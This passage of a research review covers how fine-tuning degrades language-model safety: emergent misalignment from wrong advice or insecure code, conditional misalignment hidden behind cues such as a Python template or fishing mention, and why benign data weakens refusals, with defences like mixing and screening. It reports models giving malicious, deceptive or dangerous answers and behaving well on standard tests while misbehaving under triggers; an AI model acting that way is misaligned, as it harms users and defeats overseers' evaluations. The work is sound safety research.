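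UltraMedical's gain in the robot test suggests that medical training need not make a model less safe in every setting. Nakao and Takemoto go further and infer that developers can preserve safety through deliberate design, but they did not examine how UltraMedical's developers chose their data. Li and colleagues place UltraMedical among the models trained without explicit safety constraints. If that's right, the gain did not come from added safety examples. Aloe's training data included such examples, but the Aloe models became less safe in the same test.

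At face value, those results are slight evidence against adding safety examples, but they are too confounded to support a firm conclusion. Aloe might have done even worse without the safety examples. To test this, a developer would have to train Aloe twice from the same starting model, once with the safety examples and once with an equal number of ordinary medical examples.

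## Experiments with wrong advice in everyday subjects

Training a model on wrong answers about harmless subjects, like the advice about worn-out brake pads, can make it behave badly on other subjects too. This gives developers a second reason to screen such data. Researchers have produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, with wrong advice on careers, education and car maintenance.

### The insecure code experiment

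Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Every answer contained an undisclosed security hole that the user had not asked for. The tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result.

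*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One model was trained on secure code, and another was trained on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Neither became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the requests mattered because a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher, but only a malicious one would secretly give it to a user who wanted working software.

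### Right and wrong answers in eight subjects

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to everyday advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each subject, they generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

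They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers, with three random seeds, and asked the resulting models 44 questions. Some were open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and others were requests for practical advice, such as whether it is safe to scuba dive without training. The judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

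Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, to a similar degree, while none of the sets of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, but the way the researchers counted bad answers may explain part of the difference. They used a judge that classed satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and they replaced those answers with new ones. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, so some of their bad behaviour may not have been counted. Even if both kinds of error are equally damaging, a human reviewer is more likely to miss the subtle ones.

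Real datasets are rarely wrong throughout, so Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong, but code required 75%. A company with a few outdated pages in its manual is probably well below either level. However, Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a lower bound, and they tested only one model with one short list of questions.

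The result for correct answers is also limited, because GPT-4o had written those answers itself. When Wang and colleagues trained it on harmless data written by people, it became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 training steps. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model loses less safety when it trains on answers it wrote itself.

### Why errors in one subject affect others

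Wang and colleagues studied what had changed inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. Among the features that became more active after training on wrong answers, the one with the strongest effect on misalignment normally responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour.

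One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers rewards any change that makes those answers more likely, including strengthening a malicious character. That character also has opinions about money, marriage and world government, so the model's answers on those subjects get worse too. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave in only one subject, but that training tends to produce the broader change because it is more stable and more efficient.

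The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the health advice or code was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

The loss of safety training does not fully explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version. A developer who tests only whether a model still refuses harmful requests could therefore miss the problem.

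### Whether harmless-sounding subjects are safer

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report misalignment rates for four subjects under the same conditions. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful advice about law, medicine or security. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. A judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence, with much the same thresholds as Bakman and colleagues used.

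| Training subject | 7B model, good answers | 7B model, bad answers | 32B model, bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Law | 0.3% | 25.3% | 40.8% |
| Medicine | 0.0% | 19.8% | 35.4% |
| Security | 0.1% | 26.3% | 40.8% |

Of the four subjects, code with deliberate security holes did by far the least damage to both models. Wang and colleagues saw a similar gap in GPT-4o. They attributed it to the different way they had generated the code data and to the tuned models' tendency to reply with more code, which their judge did not count as misaligned. The order of the other three subjects is less certain, because each figure comes from a single training run.

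Wrong advice on subjects that sound entirely harmless can do as much damage. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on the OpenAI study's wrong advice about cars, careers and education. The judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers aligned before training, and more than 40% misaligned after training on any one of the three subjects. These rates aren't comparable with the Qwen figures, since the questions and judges differ. Still, in GPT-4o even wrong maths and science answers did about as much damage as wrong health advice, so a harmless-sounding subject is not a good reason to skip checking the answers.

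Ranking the subjects more finely would require datasets that differ only in subject, but the existing ones differ in many other ways, including size and source. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that combines many of these datasets, lists 6,000 examples each for cars, careers and education, about 12,000 for law and about 33,000 for medicine. If the medical set did the most damage, the reason could be its size rather than its subject.

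The rates also depend on the judge's labels. The LessWrong post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* questions whether many answers labelled misaligned really are. Wang and colleagues checked samples of high-scoring answers by hand and confirmed that most deserved the label. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a result of labelling errors, but small differences between subjects could be.

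### Which wrong answers do the most damage

Paulo and colleagues wanted to know whether all wrong answers contribute equally to misalignment. The direct way to find out is to leave out one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but with 5,900 examples that would take 5,900 training runs. Training-data attribution estimates each example's effect from a single trained model instead. The standard formula is:

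influence of example m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here φ measures the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, and ∇φ is the direction of weight change that increases it fastest. ∇ℓₘ is the direction that most increases the training penalty on example m. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way. H describes how steeply the total penalty curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for weights moving more easily in some directions than in others. A positive result means that counting the example more heavily in training should make misaligned answers more common.

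H is far too big to compute for a large model, so the researchers approximated it with EK-FAC. Leaving H out and measuring only how closely the two directions line up worked almost as well. To estimate ∇φ, they had the misaligned model answer each of 44 questions ten times and compared its better and worse answers to the same question. This separated what made an answer misaligned from what all the answers shared, such as being written in English.

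They then checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each condition. After training on all the wrong career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of weight updates constant, so shorter training does not explain the differences.

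The estimates are clearly informative, but a fall from 45% to 40% is a small improvement for discarding 1,180 examples. Every answer in the set was wrong, and even those with low scores were harmful. A model trained on only the lowest-scoring 5% still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for a more damaging selection of the same size. If every answer in a dataset is wrong, the developer needs to correct or discard the whole dataset.

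Half-good, half-bad data is closer to what a company might have. Paulo and colleagues used such a mixture to compare EK-FAC attribution with WildGuard, a ready-made classifier of harmful requests and answers. WildGuard was almost perfect at telling good advice from bad, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EK-FAC scored 0.9171. Even so, removing the top 20% of examples by EK-FAC left the model slightly less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard did, because the bad examples EK-FAC picked out did more damage. Given this small advantage, WildGuard is the more practical first check, since it doesn't require the developer to train a misaligned model first.

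The highest-scoring examples tended to be confident and plainly wrong. In one, a digital strategist asks about marketing courses, and the answer is to avoid all formal education, post on social media at random and hope for the best. In one of the lowest-scoring examples, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course, and the answer recommends one for beginners. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that subtle errors did more damage, but they excluded absurd answers, which may explain the difference. Obviousness is also only a moderate predictor. When Paulo and colleagues selected examples by how wrong or overconfident they were, the misalignment rate changed less than when they used influence scores.

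A developer also can't reuse another model's scores with much confidence. All ten of the other models in the study, from the Qwen and Llama families, became misaligned when trained on the same data, but the examples that mattered most differed between models. For car advice, the correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Scores from repeated runs of a single model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Another model's scores still helped somewhat, but a model's own scores generally worked best.

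### Mixing in good answers

A developer can add good examples instead of finding the bad ones. Kaczér and colleagues took ordinary requests and helpful answers on a wide range of subjects from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and spread them evenly through the harmful training data. The number of good examples they added was 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the number of bad ones, with 5% being 270 examples.

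The researchers compared choosing good answers at random with choosing them by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The perplexity method selects good answers to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than the original model does. For each candidate, the researchers calculated the average penalty per token for unexpected text in the original model and in several deliberately misaligned ones. They then subtracted the original model's penalty from the misaligned models' penalty and divided the result by the original's. If the penalty was 1.0 in the original and 1.5 in the misaligned models, the candidate scored about 0.5. None of the misaligned models had trained on the subject under test, since a provider would not have seen a new customer's data in advance.

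Many of the top candidates were refusals, and adding them made the models less coherent, so the researchers filtered refusals out. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over code, law, medicine and security.

| Good examples added | Misaligned, random choice | Misaligned, chosen by perplexity | Incoherent, random choice | Incoherent, chosen by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
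| 1% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 11.9% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 29.6% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 26.4% | 13.4% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%, whichever way the researchers chose the examples. Choosing by perplexity mainly helped the model stay coherent as they added more data. In the 32B model, 5% was less effective. It cut the average rate from 30.3% to 5.2% with random examples and 4.5% with those chosen by perplexity, and it took 50% to bring both to about 1% or below.

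The method needs little extra computing. Adding 5% more examples makes training about 5% longer. Scoring 10,000 candidate examples for a 7B model would take roughly 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, and the same scores could be used for 100 fine-tuning runs, which would take about 80 hours in total. The added data also did not noticeably hinder learning on a harmless task. The 7B model answered 41.6% of questions in Faroese correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.3% with the chosen examples added, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

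A more serious drawback is that the model kept giving bad advice in its training subject. After training on harmful medical advice, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to 51.7% of new medical questions. With 5% of chosen examples added, the figure was 52.4%. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a defence that still let customers teach a model unusual behaviour in a narrow area. But a clinic whose training data accidentally contained errors would end up with a chatbot that still gave patients dangerous advice, even if it answered sensibly on unrelated subjects such as world government.

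It is puzzling that so few examples were enough, because in the OpenAI study a dataset of 75% correct and 25% wrong health advice still caused mild misalignment. One possible explanation is that good answers from other subjects teach the model to confine the bad behaviour to medicine, which good medical answers can't do. The two studies also used different models and tests, which may matter just as much.

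Other studies disagree about whether mixing works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined this disagreement using the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that no single property of the added data explained it. Much of the disagreement came from the tests, because longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. A low score on a few short questions is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

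### Bad behaviour that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues raise the main objection to mixing in good data. They argue that it can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it, so that the model behaves well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles the harmful part of its training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 80% were safe recipes without fish, and 20% were fish or seafood dishes containing something poisonous, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned. In GPT-4.1, misalignment was less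 confined to prompts about fishing or the sea. The model gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

The effect was much larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary chat requests and answers written by GPT-4.1, then asked eight general questions 100 times each. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer inside a Python template. Although the questions still had nothing to do with programming, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when 20% of the data was insecure code. Some misalignment remained with as little as 5% insecure code.

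Non-technical phrases can also cue misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on a mixture of bad security advice and ordinary chat, seemed well behaved until the researchers asked it to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which real users often request. With that phrase added, the more bad advice its training data contained, the more misaligned answers it gave.

Repairing a model after the harmful training seems to leave less misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on just 35 batches of four secure-code examples, which almost eliminated misaligned answers on their test. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a rate of 0.5%. Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair GPT-4o with up to 10,000 ordinary chat examples. Afterwards it misbehaved only 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, though this was still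 about ten times as often as without it. The original model's rate was zero, so the repair was incomplete, but for many uses so low a rate would matter less than the model's continued bad advice in its training subject.

Conditional misalignment also casts doubt on one of the original controls. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which users had asked for insecure code, and confirmed that it did well on the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to those questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o's answers barely changed, with 0.3% misaligned.

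These experiments are limited because the researchers planted the harmful data deliberately and knew which cues to try. They also did not test good examples chosen by perplexity, so a better choice of examples might leave less hidden misbehaviour. Mixing often lowers the rate of bad answers even when the cue is present, so the researchers do not advise against it, but they object to treating a clean score on standard questions as proof that the problem has gone.

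The standard test is poorly suited to a specialised product. A car-repair assistant, for example, mostly answers questions that resemble its training data, under a fixed system prompt and often in a fixed format. These conditions are the most likely to bring out conditional misalignment. Its developer should ask the general test questions under the same system prompt and in the same format, with car repair mentioned, and compare the answers with the original model's. Asking questions about car repair and checking the answers for correctness would catch the bad advice that mixing leaves in place.

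Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't run such a test properly, because they don't know what the training data contained. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that searching through every possible cue is practical. The developer who assembled the dataset is better placed to run the test, and can also correct or remove the wrong answers before training.

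## Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Correct answers to maths problems can weaken a model's refusals even though, unlike wrong answers, they give it no bad behaviour to imitate. Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different implications for curation. If only certain examples weaken refusals, a developer can try to find and remove them, but if almost any new data does so to some degree, the developer has to keep training the model on refusals.

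### Overlapping updates

The same weights produce answers to maths problems and answers to harmful requests, so a change made for one purpose can affect the other. The size of this side effect depends on gradients. The gradient of a penalty is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the penalty rises as that weight increases. In its simplest form, a training step moves the weights θ a short way against the task gradient, at learning rate η:

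θ_new = θ − η g_task

Let L_harm be the penalty for giving harmful answers to harmful requests, and g_harm its gradient. No such answers appear in the training data, but the step changes L_harm anyway. For a small step, the change is roughly g_harm multiplied by the change in the weights:

L_harm(θ_new) − L_harm(θ) ≈ g_harm · (−η g_task) = −η (g_task · g_harm)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is positive, the penalty on harmful answers falls and the model becomes more likely to give them.

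In an invented model with only two weights, suppose the task gradient is (3, 1) and the harmful-answer gradient is (2, −1). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the task lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.05, which makes that answer about 5% more likely.

If the developer now adds safety examples with a gradient of (−4, 2), at a weight of 0.5, the combined gradient is (3, 1) + 0.5 × (−4, 2) = (1, 2). Its product with the harmful-answer gradient is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so the step no longer makes harmful answers more likely. But its product with the task gradient falls from 10 to 5, so the model learns the task half as fast.

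The loss of progress is this large only because the two gradients in the example point in such similar directions. Their cosine, which measures this similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 0.71, and the share of progress lost is the square of the cosine. If the cosine were 0.1, cancelling the overlap in the same way would lose 1% of the progress.

If this explanation is right, screening should work. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so a developer could drop the examples with the largest products. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used gradients to pick 100 benign examples that did far more damage than 100 random ones. The overlap can occur even when the content doesn't resemble anything harmful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it had previously refused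 can also weaken its refusals of harmful ones.

### Testing the overlap explanation

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite selection. They ranked Alpaca examples with two existing methods, took the 100 that overlapped least with harmful training, and fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them. They did the same with two versions of the model with extra safety training. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

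| Starting model | Before | 100 random examples | 100 least overlapping, He's method | 100 least overlapping, Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples with little overlap reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 percentage points, but the model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests every time. Guo and colleagues conclude that overlap affects how much safety a model loses but isn't necessary for a large loss. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the least overlapping examples in Alpaca could still have positive products, and a ranking made before training only describes the gradients at the start.

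Gradients change as the weights move, and Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, built a theory on this. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g

where g is the task gradient at the start and ∇g describes how it changes as the weights move. Suppose g has no component in the few directions that matter for safety. The first term then does no harm, but the second can still push the weights in those directions. Under certain conditions, the theory shows that the drift grows at least as fast as t² and the loss of safety at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling a short training run would multiply this minimum loss by 16.

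One of those conditions is that the second term points in the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure this because it requires too much computation. Instead, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights in those directions. When they trained all the weights, this score separated most of the damaging datasets from the others. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient matching, the only damaging set made up of ordinary instruction data rather than bad advice or harmful answers. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to damage. The theory is a good reason to distrust a gradient score computed once at the start, but there is little evidence so far that the theory describes what happens with benign data.

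### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how a model starts its answer to a harmful request. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, since text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. When they started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time.

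Benign data can disturb these openings indirectly. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in task data often omit them. The model therefore assigns low probability to the first tokens of these answers, which produces unusually large gradients. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large updates also disrupt the openings of refusals.

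Most of the increase in attack success came in the first 10 training steps. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1% in those steps. More than 600 steps later, it was 25.5%. With a dataset of database queries, the rate was 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% at the end.

They then tried two remedies, a warm-up that raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps and a modified penalty that discourages changes to the first five tokens.

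| Training data | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | Protected first tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

For these benign datasets, warm-up alone prevented nearly all of the safety loss and didn't reduce task performance. Protecting the first tokens without warm-up didn't help on SAMSum. The researchers note that this protection has no effect at the very first step, so early updates can reduce safety before it starts working. Still, the table is better evidence that large early steps are harmful than that the harm occurs in the first few words. The effect may also be specific to certain models or settings. Gemma 1.1 7B, which they trained at a quarter of the learning rate, hardly lost any safety on the same three datasets.

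If safety training mainly affects the opening words of a response, short refusals should be effective safety examples because they train those words. A developer might also rewrite the openings of task answers in the model's usual style, which would fit Fraser and colleagues' finding that models lose less safety when trained on answers they generated themselves. But the results from Eiras and colleagues are hard to reconcile with rewriting openings this way. Bare multiple-choice answers should differ more from a chat model's usual style than full sentences do, yet only the data rewritten in full sentences weakened refusals.

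Safety training can also teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama 2 Chat on 256 harmful requests, with answers that often began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. After later fine-tuning on SAMSum, the attack success rate was 2.1% for this model and 23.4% for the ordinary chat model. About half of the extra training used plain refusals, which may account for part of the gain. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on examples in a staged order also made a model more resistant to unsafe text well beyond the opening words of an answer.

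### Safety behaviour that is no longer practised

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes the loss of safety after benign fine-tuning as a case of this, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) approaches it with methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on successive tasks without losing earlier skills. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) includes a related idea, "elasticity", among the current explanations. A model sees far more text in pretraining than in safety training, so further training may quickly return it to how it behaved before safety training.

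On this view, fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nothing is wrong with any of the new examples, and the damage should grow with the amount of training. Guo and colleagues found this pattern with LoRA. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an attack success rate of 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples, slightly lower than before training, but 44.8% after 5,000. General knowledge declined much less, from 68.2% to 65.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Since fine-tuning services typically use LoRA, this gradual loss is probably more relevant to their customers than the sudden collapse after 100 examples that occurred when the researchers trained all the weights. The loss also varies by model, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct reached an attack success rate of only 9.1% after the same 5,000 examples.

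A model that "forgets" its refusals seems to keep most of its ability to refuse. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples had broken a model's refusals, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with 10 safety examples. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They could also restore some refusals without training, by making answers begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256.

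They also converted each layer's activity into the words the model would produce at that point. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew stronger from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew faster and ended up higher. They then replaced the final layer's activity with the original model's, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing over complying. A large recovery is unsurprising, because the model calculates its next word almost directly from the final layer.

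Forgetting can't be the whole explanation either, because it doesn't explain why a model loses less safety when it trains on its own answers. But to the extent that forgetting is the cause, screening the new data would do little on its own, and an easy remedy would be to add a few safety examples so that the model keeps training on safe behaviour.

### Similarity to the original safety data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) examined the data that teaches a model to refuse. They expected safety training to wear off more easily when its data resembled the data a customer later used for fine-tuning. The safety data behind Llama 2 Chat isn't public, so they trained their own chat models from the 7B and 13B base versions of Llama 2. They used 52,000 ordinary conversations and a selection from 7,774 harmful prompts, with answers written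 by Llama 2 Chat.

For each later task, they ranked the safety examples by how closely a model's internal representation of them (the numbers it computes when reading a text) matched its representation of the task data. They then trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar and a random selection. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI after benign fine-tuning, for models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

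| Model and task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the safer model in all four cases, and in four more that used only 1,000 safety examples. This consistency is some evidence for the hypothesis, although most of the gaps are small enough that any one of them could be due to chance. In three of the eight cases, randomly selected safety data did worse than the most similar data, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

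The largest gap, 10.3 points for the 13B model on SAMSum, overstates the effect on durability. Before fine-tuning, the models trained on similar data already gave unsafe answers 16.7% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% for those trained on dissimilar data, so more than half of the gap may have existed from the start.

Similarity also mattered much less than adding safety examples during fine-tuning. When Hsiung and colleagues added 3% safety examples to SAMSum, the rate for the 7B model with the most similar safety data fell from 39.0% to 4.3%. Their main advice is for providers, who could compare a customer's data with the safety data of several models and fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar. Customers usually can't do this because they don't have the safety data.

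The study also found that uniform data can be especially damaging. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca requests for lists, the 7B model trained on all the safety examples gave unsafe answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% after fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful pairs. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a narrow set of examples. Overlapping updates could also explain the result, because harmful instructions are often written as lists of steps.

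### Measurable features of a dataset

Checking simple properties of a dataset, such as answer length, is easier than computing gradients. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that predict a loss of safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on Alpaca, about 500 legal examples, 476 cybersecurity examples, 1,131 electrical engineering examples, and two deliberately harmful datasets. They tested the models with three automated attacks that search for wording to get past refusals.

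The original model's average attack success rate was 18.8%. It rose to 20.0% after fine-tuning on engineering data, 20.4% after Alpaca, and 21.7% after either legal or cybersecurity data, compared with 42.5% and 61.7% after the two harmful datasets. The rates for individual attacks move in steps of 1.25 points, which implies 80 test prompts per attack. On that basis, the rise after legal data is 7 more successes in 240 attempts.

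Pandey and colleagues then correlated 13 dataset features with the attack success rate, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Six of the correlations were statistically significant. The attack success rate tended to be higher for datasets with longer answers (0.71), more toxic prompts (0.71), more toxic answers (0.70) and more varied vocabulary in the prompts (0.61). It tended to be lower for datasets with more positive prompts (−0.66) and more varied vocabulary in the answers (−0.71).

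These results look more certain than they are. A correlation of 0.71 across six datasets has a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The reported value of 0.0009 fits 18 observations, so the researchers appear to have counted each dataset once for each attack. But three attacks on the same model aren't independent evidence about its training data. The two harmful datasets also have by far the highest attack success rates, so any feature they share could produce a strong correlation, whether or not it matters in harmless data.

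The researchers then ran a causal mediation analysis, which split each feature's effect into a part that works through how much the model's internal representations shifted during training and a part that doesn't (the direct effect). For prompt toxicity, nearly all of the estimated effect went through this shift (0.82 out of 0.88). For toxic answers, they highlight a direct effect of 0.84, but its p-value is 0.59, so the data are compatible with no direct effect.

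A mediation analysis supports a causal conclusion only if no other factor explains the pattern. These six datasets differ in subject, size, style and toxicity, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of any one feature. To test whether long answers weaken refusals, a researcher would need to compare versions of one dataset that differ only in answer length. Without that comparison, a developer has little reason to discard harmless examples for being long or using varied words.

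### Where the explanations conflict

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The product of two gradients sums contributions from every token, and the first few tokens have the largest gradients, so shallow safety training may explain where much of the overlap occurs. Forgetting describes what happens when nothing in the new data counteracts the weakening of refusals. Similarity to safety data may also partly reflect overlap, because safety data consists of harmful requests, and examples that resemble the data may also resemble those requests. Springer and colleagues are more sceptical about similarity and cite research in which it poorly predicted the effects of fine-tuning.

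The main disagreement is about how much the choice of task examples matters. Guo and colleagues found that careful screening reduced the damage but left most of it in place, at least when they trained all the weights on 100 examples. This suggests that overlap is not the only cause, since screening would otherwise have prevented the damage.

Adding safety examples is less disputed. They can cancel overlapping updates, train the opening words of a refusal and keep the model practised at refusing, so a developer can try them without knowing which explanation is right. Springer and colleagues argue that better data curation can't fix the problem, but their theorem covers only early training. Once the weights drift far enough to weaken refusals, safety examples in the data produce a gradient that pushes the weights back. Guo and colleagues repaired their models with 10 examples, which suggests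 that this push may not need to be large, although they added the examples after the benign fine-tuning, not during it.

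## Tests of screening: finding and removing risky examples

Screening works only if a developer can tell which harmless-looking examples weaken a model's refusals. Most studies test a scoring method by training a model on the highest-scoring examples and showing that it becomes unsafe. This is good evidence that the score detects something, but a developer would train on the examples left after removing the risky ones. Far fewer studies test whether those are safe to train on.

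### Moderation filters

The usual way to screen training data is to run a moderation model such as Llama Guard over it. The model classifies each prompt-response pair by its content, so a maths problem with a correct answer passes.

Llama Guard also gives a probability that a pair is unsafe, and in *DataShield* Zhang and colleagues used this to rank examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest probabilities, which raised its attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 12.75% to 82.5%. The 1,000 examples with the lowest probabilities raised it to 66.75%, and random sets of 1,000 raised it to only 37%. The highest probabilities did pick out damaging data, but it is odd that both ends of the ranking did more damage than random examples. Two gradient-based rankings showed the same pattern, so the random figure may be unusually low.

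The filter may have worked this well partly because Dolly isn't entirely harmless. One example that *DataShield* ranked as risky is a request for ways to trick a parent into believing the user is ill, with an answer explaining how to fake a fever with a light bulb. The filter would have much less to detect in a set of school maths problems.

Filtering for data quality does not remove the safety risk either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that examples with high quality scores can still weaken a model's refusals.

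### Similarity to known harmful examples

Much of the later work builds on *What is in Your Safe Data?*, which scores each benign example by comparing it with a few known harmful ones. One version compares the model's internal representations at the last token of each answer and looks for the benign examples whose representations are closest to those of the harmful examples.

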